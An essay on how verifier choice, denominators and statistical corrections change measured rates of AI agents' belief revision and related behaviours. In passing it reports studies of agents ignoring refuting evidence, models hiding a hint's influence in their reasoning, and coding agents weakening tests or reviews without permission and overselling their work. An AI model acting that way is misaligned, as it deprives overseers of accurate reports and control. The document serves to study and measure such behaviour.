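Longer traces also give an agent more chances to revise a belief or ignore evidence at least once, so length can raise both rates. Claude made the most tool calls and has the highest rate of both. Some of the gap between Claude's 41% and GPT-4o's 21% may come from the length of their traces. Measuring revisions per opportunity to revise would reduce this problem.

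When a conversation no longer fitted into the model's context, the harness shortened earlier messages, including tool outputs, to 100 characters. The agent couldn't then use the removed text to revise a belief. Some runs also stopped at a step limit, so any revision the agent might have made later went unobserved. In a separate set of 773 traces, expert annotators marked the step limit as reached 94 times. The paper doesn't explain how the graph analysis treated such runs.

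### What the validation measured

Three experts reviewed the annotator's work on 25 traces. They agreed with it on 95.7% of items and with each other on 92.6%. The experts' agreement with each other had a PABAK of 0.853 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues say the kappa is low because nearly every item received the verdict "correct".

This also indicates that the experts judged whether the labels and links in the graph were correct, so the 95.7% is the share of the annotator's items that they approved. They could not judge links that the annotator had failed to draw, and the paper describes no search for them. A missing link can make evidence look ignored or a belief look unchanged. The validation therefore supports the annotator's precision but leaves its sensitivity unknown.

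The experts also disagreed about which items were wrong. One rejected about 56 of 433 links, agreeing with the annotator on 87.1% of them, and another rejected only 1, agreeing on 99.8%. These two experts agreed with each other on only 86.8% of links. The published percentages imply that they rejected no link or label in common, which explains why they agreed with the annotator more than with each other.

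Ríos-García and colleagues take the high agreement as evidence that the annotator performs within the range of human experts. That doesn't follow, because an expert who approves everything would agree perfectly with any annotator. A fairer comparison would need graphs that experts built from scratch, and the paper reports none.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also find more revisions when it annotates its own traces, because it may follow its own style of reasoning more easily. This would widen the gap with the other agents. The paper doesn't break down the experts' verdicts by agent, so readers can't tell whether this happened. The annotator ran at a temperature of 0.7, so the same trace can receive different labels on different runs. The paper doesn't report how much the rates would change between runs.

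### Two sets of figures in one paper

The appendix contains two incompatible sets of rates. Its text discusses "both annotated models", Claude and GPT-4o, and gives figures that differ from those in its own table, sometimes by a factor of ten or more:

| | Claude, in the text | Claude, in the table | GPT-4o, in the text | GPT-4o, in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief revised after a refutation | 4% | 41% | 1% | 21% |
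| No hypothesis ever revised | 47% | 57% | 67% | 78% |
| Some evidence unused | 88% | 81% | 88% | 77% |
| Some hypothesis never tested | 66% | 48% | 62% | 44% |
| A judgement leads to a new test | At most 1% | 47% | At most 1% | 62% |

The headline 26% fits the table and not the text. The April paper doesn't explain the difference, and LamaLab's site cites only that preprint.

The most likely explanation is that the text describes an earlier round of annotation and wasn't updated after the prompts or patterns changed. This is an inference, but the text covers two models and the table three, and the paper compares an "initial round" of annotation with an "optimized round". What counted as a refutation may also have changed between rounds. The share of Claude's traces containing any revision is 53% in the text and 43% in the table, but the share containing a revision driven by a refutation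 is 4% in the text and 41% in the table.

If this is right, a change to the verifier raised Claude's measured belief-revision rate from 4% to 41%. Expert approval would have been a weak check on this change, because the experts had already agreed with the annotator on 89.3% of items in the initial round.

Another of the paper's claims, that breakdowns are consistently more prevalent than productive patterns for all three models, depends on whether one adds or averages the rates in its table. The average breakdown appears in 30% of Claude's traces and the average productive pattern in 36%. For GPT-4o, the figures are 29% and 36%. Only GPT-OSS has a higher average for breakdowns, at 24% against 16%. Adding the rates puts breakdowns ahead for every model, but there are 11 kinds of breakdown and only 7 productive patterns.

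### Reasons to think revision really was uncommon

To its credit, the study makes these problems visible by printing its prompts, defining its patterns explicitly and publishing its traces. Two experts revised the prompts on 50 traces until both were satisfied with the annotations. Every label and link needed a supporting quotation, which discourages invention, but the program that checked the quotations kept those that did not match the trace exactly. It logged 20,749 mismatches, some of which may be as trivial as a changed symbol.

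Some failures are also obvious to any reader. In one trace, the agent proposed that a molecule was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the experimental spectrum showed one from three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted it as its final answer, dismissing the mismatch as a possible error in the simulation.

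The hand-annotated set provides a partial check that doesn't depend on the graphs. Experts read 773 traces by Claude and GPT-4o, in both harnesses, and marked each point where an agent recognized a dead end and tried another approach. They found 176 such points, so at most 23% of the traces contained one. They also marked 1,465 steps where an agent repeated tool calls without taking in new information. The experts evidently did not find frequent changes of approach, though only one expert read each trace, and changing approach is not the same as changing a belief.

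Studies that used other methods also found little revision. Most of the models that Salimi and colleagues tested on threat attribution kept their first answer, and Takahara and Mizoguchi's planning agent stated no belief updates. *Position*, a paper about AI scientists that defend claims their own data contradict, reports a related failure in which a coding agent used incorrect reasoning to reach results that looked right. This happened in 4 of the agent's 20 attempts to rediscover a known method of identifying particles, and in 4 of 8 attempts by agents built on two other models.

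It is therefore plausible that these agents revised their beliefs less often than they should have. The evidence is weaker for the abstract's claim that the patterns persist even when agents are given most of a successful run to continue from. For those runs, the paper reports success rates rather than belief-revision rates. Success did improve in the hypothesis-driven domains once agents had nearly the whole run.

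### The figure in the press

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that agents revised their output in response to contrary evidence "only 26 percent of the time". The figure is a share of traces, but the article presents it as a share of occasions. Takahara and Mizoguchi's wording is easy to misread in the same way.

The article reports the 68% figure better, explaining that agents ignored evidence "at least once" in that share of tasks, a qualification the paper's abstract omits. It gives the number of annotated tasks as 619, while the paper gives 626. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that even with clear contrary evidence, the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan". But in the study's table, Claude changed a hypothesis after a refutation in 41% of its traces.

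## Same traces, different verifiers, different rates

The two sets of figures in the 26% study, such as 4% and 41% for Claude, probably come from two versions of one annotator, but the paper doesn't confirm this. A cleaner test is to apply several verifiers to the same traces. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) did this for a related behaviour, whether a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. It is the best-controlled evidence of how much a rate can depend on the verifier, although it did not measure belief revision.

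### Three classifiers and 10,276 cases

Young gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a particular wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Three classifiers then labelled the reasoning in every one of these cases:

- A list of 38 text patterns, covering phrases such as "professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4%.
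- A pipeline found one in 82.6%. It accepted any case that matched the phrase list, and sent the rest to three language models, which decided by majority vote.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged every case on its own, found one in 69.7%.

The phrase list's figure is the least certain, because the paper's results average 74% by model but 82% by type of hint. The figures for the pipeline and Sonnet are consistent, so comparing those two is safer.

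| What the hint was | Pipeline | Sonnet | Only the pipeline accepted | Only Sonnet accepted | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion (sycophancy) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer (consistency) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Tags that looked like an answer key (metadata) | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| A leaked answer key (unethical) | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |
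| The answer the grading program expected (grader) | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| All hints | 82.6% | 69.7% | 2,046 | 722 | 0.28 |

The overall gap of 12.9 percentage points understates how often the two classifiers disagreed. They disagreed on 2,768 cases, or 27%, but some of the disagreements cancelled out when Young calculated the rates. For grader hints, the rates differ by only 3 points, although the classifiers disagreed on 19% of the cases.

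On sycophancy hints, Sonnet behaved like a stricter version of the pipeline. The pipeline accepted all but 2 of the 1,097 cases that Sonnet accepted, plus 883 others. Their kappa was 0.06, close to what random labelling would give, but about 0.06 is the highest value possible when one classifier accepts 97% of cases and the other accepts 54%.

The gaps also varied by model. For Qwen3.5-27B, the pipeline's rate was 98.9% and Sonnet's was 68.3%, a difference of 30.6 points. For Seed-1.6-Flash, Sonnet's rate was 2.6 points higher than the pipeline's.

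### A mention or a reason

Young attributes most of the disagreement to what the classifiers check for. The phrase list detects mentions of the hint, while Sonnet was instructed to judge whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning depended on it. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and writes that it also arrives at B. The phrase list counts this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet does not, because the stated reason for the answer is the chemistry.

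Both readings are defensible. The model had given a different answer without the hint, so its chemical reasoning is probably not the whole reason it chose B. But both classifiers can assess only what the text presents as the cause of the answer, which may differ from the actual cause. Young had no human labels to show which classifier was closer to a careful reader's opinion.

The difference between a mention and a reason doesn't explain everything. According to Young's companion paper, *Lie to Me* (2026), the three models in the pipeline received the same "load-bearing" prompt as Sonnet. The pipeline therefore mixes two definitions. A case with a listed phrase passes on a mention alone, and only the others have to show dependence. The 722 cases that only Sonnet accepted contained no listed phrase, and the three models had rejected them under the same definition Sonnet used. So at least 7%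 of all cases came out differently for some other reason. The models may have interpreted the prompt differently, or the pipeline may have cut off the acknowledgement, since it kept only the first 4,000 characters of the text.

Rates from separate papers are even harder to compare. For DeepSeek-R1, the pipeline gave 94.8% and Sonnet 74.8%, while an earlier study by Chen and colleagues reported 39%. That study also used less explicit hints and possibly a different version of the model, so the verifier is only one possible reason for the gap.

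### How far this carries over to belief revision

Verifiers of belief revision face a similar choice. If an agent writes "that's odd for silver" when the precipitate dissolves, a verifier can count this as a reaction to the evidence, or it can require the agent to give up silver because of it. The annotator in the 26% study had to label "only what is explicitly present in text", according to the prompt that Ríos-García and colleagues published. The one exception was that it could infer an unstated commitment if the agent's actions implied that it was refusing to revise an answer. It was not allowed to infer a revision that the agent didn't state.

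The choice of verifier could matter more for belief revision than it did in Young's study. Young knew where each hint was and that the model's answer had changed after it. A verifier of belief revision often has to find the old belief, the evidence against it and the new belief, and can get any of them wrong. Experiments avoid most of this problem if the agent states its answer before and after seeing the evidence.

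No published study appears to have scored agents' belief revisions with several independent verifiers. The closest is d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's comparison of three detectors of "reasoning shifts" in models that answered without tools. The phrase list alone flagged 15 times as many traces as the strictest definition in mathematics, 2.6 times as many in sliding-block puzzles (0.60% against 0.23%), and 1.6 times as many in crosswords (0.13% against 0.08%). Even if the absolute rates are doubtful, these ratios suggest that no fixed factor converts one verifier's rate into another's.

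One of their conclusions did hold with every detector. Mathematics traces with a shift were less accurate than those without one, by 4 percentage points with the phrase list, 14 when GPT-4o also had to confirm the shift, and 28 with the strictest definition. The last figure is partly an artefact, because the strictest definition counts only problems that the model had failed earlier in training. After d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem, they could not distinguish that difference from zero.

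### One set of traces, several revision rates

The following example shows how much each choice can matter. All of its numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 100 traces contain the following:

| What happened | Traces |
|---|---|
| Evidence refuted a belief, and the agent said that it had changed its mind | 15 |
| Evidence refuted a belief, and the agent changed its mind silently | 9 |
| Evidence refuted a belief, and the judge cannot tell what the agent did | 6 |
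| Evidence refuted a belief, and the agent kept it | 20 |
| Evidence refuted a belief, and the run stopped before the agent responded | 10 |
| No evidence refuted a belief, and the run finished | 35 |
| No evidence refuted a belief, and the run stopped early | 5 |

The baseline counts only stated revisions, divides by all traces, and treats undecided and censored traces as "no revision". Each row below changes only one choice from the baseline. For simplicity, every trace has 30 steps and each stated revision takes one step.

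| Choice changed | Calculation | Revision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 / 100 | 15% |
| Definition: silent revisions also count | 24 / 100 | 24% |
| Denominator: only traces where evidence refuted a belief | 15 / 60 | 25% |
| Default: undecided traces count as revisions | 21 / 100 | 21% |
| Censored runs: left out | 15 / 85 | 18% |
| Unit: steps instead of traces | 15 / 3,000 | 0.5% |
| Unit: traces, but a judge labels each step and one positive step is enough | 37 / 100 | 37% |

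In the last row, the judge finds all 15 stated revisions but also wrongly flags 1% of steps as revisions. The other rows use the same correct labels and differ only in how the labels are counted.

The effects of these choices can also add up. A researcher who counts silent revisions, uses only traces where evidence refuted a belief, and leaves out the undecided and censored ones gets 24 out of 44, or 55%. This rate comes closest to measuring how often the agents responded to contrary evidence, but the researcher has to assume that the 16 omitted traces would have turned out like the rest. The rate would be 40% if none of them contained a revision and 67% if all of them did.

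The baseline is close to the method used by Ríos-García and colleagues, who required explicit text, divided by all annotated traces, and told the annotator to leave out anything uncertain. Changing any of those three choices raises the rate in this example. The example doesn't show how much the 26% would rise, because that depends on how many real traces fall into each group.

Leaving out censored runs makes little difference here, and might make even less in practice, since only 8% of agent runs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) hit the step limit. Leaving them out matters more when one agent is stopped far more often than another.

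A difference in unit has by far the largest effect but is also the easiest to notice, since few readers would mistake 0.5% of steps for a share of traces. Aneesh and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting backtracking phrases both per 1,000 tokens and as the share of traces with at least one. A trace-level rate built from step labels is easier to misread, because it looks the same as a rate from a judge that read each trace as a whole.

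### Small errors on many steps

The earlier calculation for step-by-step judging works for any false-alarm rate $f$ per step and any number of steps $n$. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $f = 1\%$ and $n = 30$, this is $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or 26%. A step-by-step judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would therefore report a revision in 26% of 30-step traces that contain none. This matches the figure from Ríos-García and colleagues only by coincidence, because their rule required a pattern of linked steps rather than one positive label.

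Longer traces make this worse. The chance of at least one false alarm is 10% for a 10-step trace and 45% for a 60-step trace. Runs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* average about 60 steps. An agent that takes more steps would seem to revise its beliefs more often, even if the judge treated all agents' steps alike.

Real errors are rarely independent. A judge that mistakes a phrase an agent often uses for a revision may repeat the mistake several times in one trace. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, a 30-step trace has 0.3 false alarms on average. If false alarms always came in threes, they would affect 10% of traces, instead of the 26% expected if they were independent. Testing the whole procedure on clean traces would measure the actual percentage.

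If errors are independent, a verifier needs a false-alarm rate below about 0.17% per step to falsely flag fewer than 5% of 30-step traces. Confirming that rate would take roughly 2,000 clean steps with no false alarms, so it is usually easier to check the positive labels a second time.

Judges can also disagree about which step matters. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, three judges based on different models chose exactly the same step as the point of failure in only 3 of 57 traces. Finding a failure is a different task from finding a revision, but labels for whole traces may well be more reliable than labels for steps.

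### When rankings survive

Someone who only wants to know which agent revises its beliefs more often may not need the exact rates. If every verifier ranked the agents in the same order, the choice of verifier would matter much less.

Rankings sometimes stay nearly the same when the judge changes. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) reports scores from two judges, built on Qwen and Gemini models, for the same 2,070 agent runs. The judges' scores differed in level, but when the runs for each agent set-up were averaged, both judges ranked the set-ups almost identically on one metric, with a rank correlation of 0.999. Both judges used the same definitions, prompts and inputs, and neither was given the name of the model it was scoring.

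Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives the condition under which an order is safe. Li studied judges of whether agents succeed at tasks, but the algebra applies to any yes-or-no label. If an agent's true revision rate is $p$, a verifier with sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$ will on average report

$$q = Se\,p + (1-Sp)(1-p).$$

If the verifier has the same sensitivity and specificity on agents A and B, then

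$$q_B - q_A = (Se + Sp - 1)(p_B - p_A).$$

As long as $Se + Sp$ is greater than 1, meaning the verifier does better than chance, the agents stay in the right order on average, but the gap between them shrinks. Suppose A revises in 30% of traces and B in 40%. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% for both, the reported rates are 31% and 38%. The gap is 7 points instead of 10, so detecting it takes about twice as many traces.

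Now suppose B makes more of its revisions silently, so the verifier's sensitivity on B's traces is only 50%. B's reported rate falls to 26%, below A's 31%. The reported rates now put the agents in the wrong order because the agents write differently. Small differences in the verifier's error rates can also reverse the order when the agents' true rates are close.

A verifier can also favour one agent even when its error rates on each task are the same for both. For example, if it is accurate in chemistry but poor at circuits, it can favour A when A makes most of its revisions in chemistry and B makes most of its in circuits.

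Li found such problems in real comparisons. Three judges scored code written by 35 versions of a coding agent, and Li checked the scores against the results of running tests. The judges' rankings correlated with the test rankings at 0.71 to 0.79, but when Li used each judge to compare 20 pairs of versions, eight of the 60 comparisons showed upgrades that the test results could not establish. The judges also wrongly accepted more failed code from more capable agents. In a separate test of two customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalized a procedural habit that the benchmark's own scoring ignored. This reversal is arguably as much a difference in definition as an error.

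*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also suggests that a judge's errors depend on the agent it is scoring. Correcting one web agent's score with error rates estimated on other web agents gave results that ranged from 10 percentage points too high to 19 too low.

Models can change rank when the definition changes too, as Young's rankings show. Qwen3.5-27B was first of the 12 models under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Of the 66 pairs of models, 15 changed order. The rank correlation was 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale moved only from second to first, and Seed-1.6-Flash was last both times.

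Qwen fell in the ranking partly because of how it responded to the professor's opinion. Sonnet classified Qwen's reasoning as dependent on the hint in only 24.2% of those cases, compared with 96.4% of the cases with a grader hint. Qwen mentioned nearly every hint, so it scored very well on a test of mentions. Another model might mention fewer hints but usually present them as reasons. Two such models can swap ranks when the classifier changes, even if neither classifier makes a mistake.

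Verifiers that use the same definition can still rank models differently. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), a second judge using the same rubrics as the first reproduced the main findings, but some model rankings depended on the judge.

A loose verifier can also hide differences because nearly every trace passes. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports backtracking at several levels in answers to mathematics competition problems. At Level 2, 93% to 96% of correct traces and almost 100% of wrong ones contained a qualifying backtrack, a gap of 4 to 7 points. At Level 3, which fewer traces reached, the gap was 18 to 22 points.

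A difference between two set-ups of the same agents can disappear altogether when their traces are re-scored. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, re-scored messages from teams of three agents planning a trip, where one agent's instructions named the wrong destination. When the agents could read each other's messages, the original judge's error score rose from 0.29 to 0.55. This suggested that the mistake was spreading, but the judge had counted every mention of a wrong fact, including messages in which an agent pointed out that a teammate's destination didn't match the task.

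Rodrigues had three new judges separate wrong facts that an agent asserted from those it attributed to someone else. The score still rose by 0.20 when both kinds were counted, but when only assertions were counted it fell by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from no change. The result is provisional because there are no human labels yet and only 10 trials in which the agents read each other's messages. In later trials with two Claude judges, the change was −0.05 if both judges had to find an assertion and +0.02 if one was enough.

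A study of belief revision could make the same mistake. If a new harness prompts agents to review their old hypotheses, they will write more sentences such as "I first thought it was silver". A verifier that counts these sentences would produce a higher belief-revision rate, even if the agents changed their minds no more often than before.

Scoring the same traces with a second, stricter verifier is a cheap way to check for such problems. Labeling all 10,276 of Young's cases with Sonnet cost $49. If two agents swap ranks, the builder should check by hand whether the verifiers apply different definitions or one of them mislabels a particular agent's traces. If the ranking holds, it is more credible but not certain, because both verifiers may miss the same silent revisions.

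## Correcting and reporting a measured rate

Comparing two verifiers can show that a rate is doubtful, but estimating the true rate requires traces whose correct labels are known. Researchers use these traces in two main ways. They measure the verifier's sensitivity and specificity and use them to correct the reported rate, or they measure the average difference between the verifier's labels and human labels.

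### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Li's formula gives the rate $q$ that a verifier with sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$ will report on average when the true revision rate is $p$. Rearranged, it is

$$q = (1-Sp) + (Se+Sp-1)\,p.$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator subtracts the false alarms that would occur if there were no true cases, and dividing by the denominator scales up what is left.

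Suppose a verifier reports a belief-revision rate of 26%. If its sensitivity is 0.60 and its specificity is 0.95, the true rate is (0.26 − 0.05) / 0.55, or about 38%. If its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.85, the true rate is (0.26 − 0.15) / 0.75, or about 15%. These error rates are hypothetical. Ríos-García and colleagues also reported 26%, but their figure can't be corrected this way because their validation didn't establish the annotator's sensitivity.

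The formula is unreliable for a poor verifier. If $Se + Sp$ is close to 1, the denominator is close to zero and small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result. If the measured rate is lower than $1-Sp$, the result is negative, and researchers usually report it as zero.

If a verifier flags nothing, rescaling cannot correct its measured rate, because any multiple of zero is zero. The ordering-agent judge that Zhang and colleagues tested flagged nothing in a batch in which people confirmed 23 defects. They calculate that if a judge with a sensitivity of about 0.2 flagged 10% of cases, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%. That range is only a rough illustration, because they had measured the judge's recall on recurring problems, not on single turns.

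### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects a judge's rate by the judge's average error on a random sample that people have also labelled, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Suppose a judge labels 2,000 traces and finds a revision in 26% of them. People then label 100 of these traces, drawn at random, and find revisions in 34, while the judge found revisions in 24 of the same 100. The judge's rate was 10 points too low on this sample, so the estimate for the full set is 36%.

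A tuned version, called PPI++, gives the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat p = \text{human rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on the large set} - \text{judge's rate on the labelled set}).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary PPI. The tuned version uses the $\lambda$ that makes the estimate most precise. If the judge is useless, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

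The same 100 labels also allow a Rogan-Gladen correction. Suppose the judge found 22 of the 34 revisions and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 66 traces. Its sensitivity is then 65% and its specificity 97%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 34% | ±9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 37% | ±11 points |
| PPI | 36% | ±7 points |
| Tuned PPI | 35% | ±7 points |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate can be less precise than one based on human labels alone. Lee and colleagues, who recommend the correction, worked out when this happens. Their condition implies that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be about 85% for the corrected estimate to be more precise when the true rate is 50%, and about 88% when it is 26%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, was accurate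 enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen, and that the two are equally precise only if the judge is perfect. On Chatbot Arena data with human labels for a tenth of the votes, their 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. However, each comparison had fewer than 50 labelled votes, and the judges were weak, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to between 1.14 and 1.46.

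### When the labelled traces differ from the rest

PPI assumes that the judge's average error is the same on the labelled traces as on the others. If builders label a random sample of traces, the two averages differ only by chance. But builders often reuse labels from an earlier study, or choose traces where they expect many revisions.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, and 60% of the labelled traces contain a revision but only 38% of the rest do. The judge reports 38% on the labelled traces, which is 22 points too low. It reports 26% on the rest, and PPI adds the 22 points to get 48%, which is 10 points too high. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 38%, because it only requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same on both sets.

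Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They held the true rate at 50% in the main data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased, while PPI became biased. Chen and colleagues leave such shifts to future work. The two papers therefore disagree less than their recommendations suggest, because each group recommends the method that performed better under the conditions it studied.

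For a belief-revision study, I would label a random sample of the traces being scored and use tuned PPI. Rogan-Gladen is better when the labelled traces come from elsewhere, but only if the judge has the same error rates on both sets of traces. That is a strong assumption if, for example, the labelled traces came from an agent that announced its revisions and the new agent revises silently.

### Errors that differ between agents

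Suppose that agents A and B both revise their beliefs in 40% of traces. The verifier's specificity is 0.95 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.9 for A, which announces its revisions, and 0.5 for B, which often doesn't. The measured rates are

$$q_A = 0.9(0.4) + 0.05(0.6) = 39\%, \qquad q_B = 0.5(0.4) + 0.05(0.6) = 23\%.$$

The verifier created a 16-point difference between two agents that behave the same way. Correcting each agent with its own sensitivity gives 40% for both. Correcting both with the average sensitivity of 0.7 gives 52% and 28%, a gap of 25 points, so a shared correction makes the comparison worse than no correction.

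Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from a standard benchmark, and a judge marked the answers. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate:

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw labels | −12.7 | −17 to −8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49 to −19 |
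| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −64 to +53 |
| Tuned PPI, separate labels | +14.9 | +6 to +24 |

The shared correction picked the wrong winner with high apparent confidence. Tuned PPI got the direction of the difference right, but its interval still excluded the true value.

Fiedler recommends reporting $J = Se + Sp - 1$ separately for each model. $J$ is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Here it was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, a warning sign that the shared correction could mislead. A shared correction can also mislead when the difference in $J$ is small. On mathematics questions the difference was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction showed a gap of 9 points between two models that were practically tied.

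The same problem affects comparisons between prompts or harnesses. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then followed up with prompts that applied different kinds of pressure. An automatic scorer looked for unsupported claims. Its overall F1 was high, at 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38 responses) to 33.3% (7 of 21) depending on the prompt. With so few responses, part of that range may be chance.

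The scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one. When a second rater labelled the same 300 pairs of responses, the difference fell to 2.3 points and was compatible with zero. That rater was also a language model, so the lower figure isn't necessarily the right one. For another pair of prompts, Crayton tried a Rogan-Gladen correction based on 48 labelled responses per prompt, but the resulting interval of −15 to +20 points was too wide to use.

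Crayton advises checking the comparison itself. To test whether a new harness increases belief revision, a researcher could run the old and new harnesses on the same tasks, have people label a sample of the matched pairs, and compare the difference in revision rates under the human labels with the difference under the verifier's.

### Rare behaviours

When a behaviour is rare, the accuracy of its measured rate depends almost entirely on the verifier's specificity. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research group Transluce, used language-model judges on 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. One judge looked for monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens tests or reviews without permission. The other looked for overselling, in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. In SWE-chat, the public part of the data,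 the judges found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

A judge with a specificity of 98% would flag 2% of sessions even if no agent had done anything wrong, so false positives alone could produce the whole figure. The results contain some evidence against this. The same judges found severe cases in only 0.0% and 0.1% of roughly 3,600 sessions from Transluce's own staff, so their specificity on those sessions was at least about 99.9%. It could still be lower on SWE-chat, where sessions may contain more ambiguous cases. If it were 99.5% there, about a quarter of the severe flags would be false.

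Transluce checked its labels in several ways, mostly to prevent false alarms in severe cases:

- The researchers ran each rubric on 100 randomly chosen sessions, spot-checked those flagged as severe, and rewrote the rubric.
- They compared the judge's labels with a small hand-labelled set.
- GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote the strongest case against each severe flag and decided whether to overturn it. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the rubric again.

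These are sensible ways to improve a rubric, but they don't measure its error rates. At a 2% rate, 100 random sessions contain about two severe cases. The write-up reports no sensitivity or specificity, and it reports that the judges had trouble with lies of omission, such as an agent calling its work ready to merge without having run the required review.

The 1.9% rate also depends heavily on one user, whose sessions contained 41 of the roughly 95 severe evasion cases, perhaps because that user had written detailed review rules that the agent could break. Without those 41 cases, the rate would be about 1.1%. Counting all cases of monitor evasion, not only the severe ones, raises the rate to 14.7%.

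*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Its rule of thumb is to correct the measured rate once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of it. By that rule, a measured rate of 1.9% needs correcting if the judge's specificity is below 99.8%. Confirming that a judge meets this standard would take about 1,600 clean sessions with no false alarms.

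Having people read all 95 flagged sessions takes much less work. That removes the false alarms but doesn't find the misses. If people read 300 random unflagged sessions and found no severe case, the true share of severe cases among unflagged sessions could still be as high as 1%, more than half the measured rate. Pinterest's sampling method helps estimate the misses. A model that is cheap to run gives every item a risk score, and riskier items have a higher chance of selection. Each selected item is weighted by the inverse of that chance, so a session with a 1-in-10 chance counts as 10 sessions. The sample contains many more true cases than a simple random one, and the weights keep the estimate unbiased.

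### Intervals that count every source of error

If a judge flags 26% of 2,000 traces, the usual 95% interval is 24% to 28%. This interval accounts only for chance variation in which traces were sampled, not for errors in the judge's labels. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, such intervals almost never contained the true rate, except where the judge's false positives and false negatives cancelled out.

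For the Rogan-Gladen estimate $\hat p$, the variance has three parts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-\hat p)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \hat p^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right].$$

The first comes from the $n$ traces that the judge labelled. The other two come from estimating specificity on $m_0$ true non-cases and sensitivity on $m_1$ true cases. In the example with 100 human labels, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the last two. Having the judge label millions of traces instead of 2,000 would reduce the margin only from 11.0 points to 10.6, so the money would be better spent on human labels.

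Researchers often run an agent several times on each task, and runs of the same task tend to have similar results. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows that treating every run as a new task leaves the average unchanged but gives the wrong standard error. According to *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), more runs per task reduce only the error from an agent's inconsistency on a task and don't make the set of tasks more representative.

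The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike runs of the same task are, from 0 for no more alike than runs of different tasks to 1 for identical. With an average of $\bar m$ runs per task, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (\bar m - 1)\,\text{ICC}.$$

If the 2,000 traces came from 200 tasks with 10 runs each and the ICC were 0.3, the variance of the measured rate would be 3.7 times as large as with independent traces. The traces would give about as much precision as 540 independent ones, and the margin of error around the raw 26% would nearly double, from 1.9 to 3.7 percentage points.

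Other kinds of grouping matter too. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates how many questions it takes to separate models with neighbouring ranks on a benchmark of about 12,000 questions. Separating the fourth and fifth models would take 432 questions if all questions were independent, but 13,621, more than the benchmark contains, after allowing for similarities within each of the 14 subjects.

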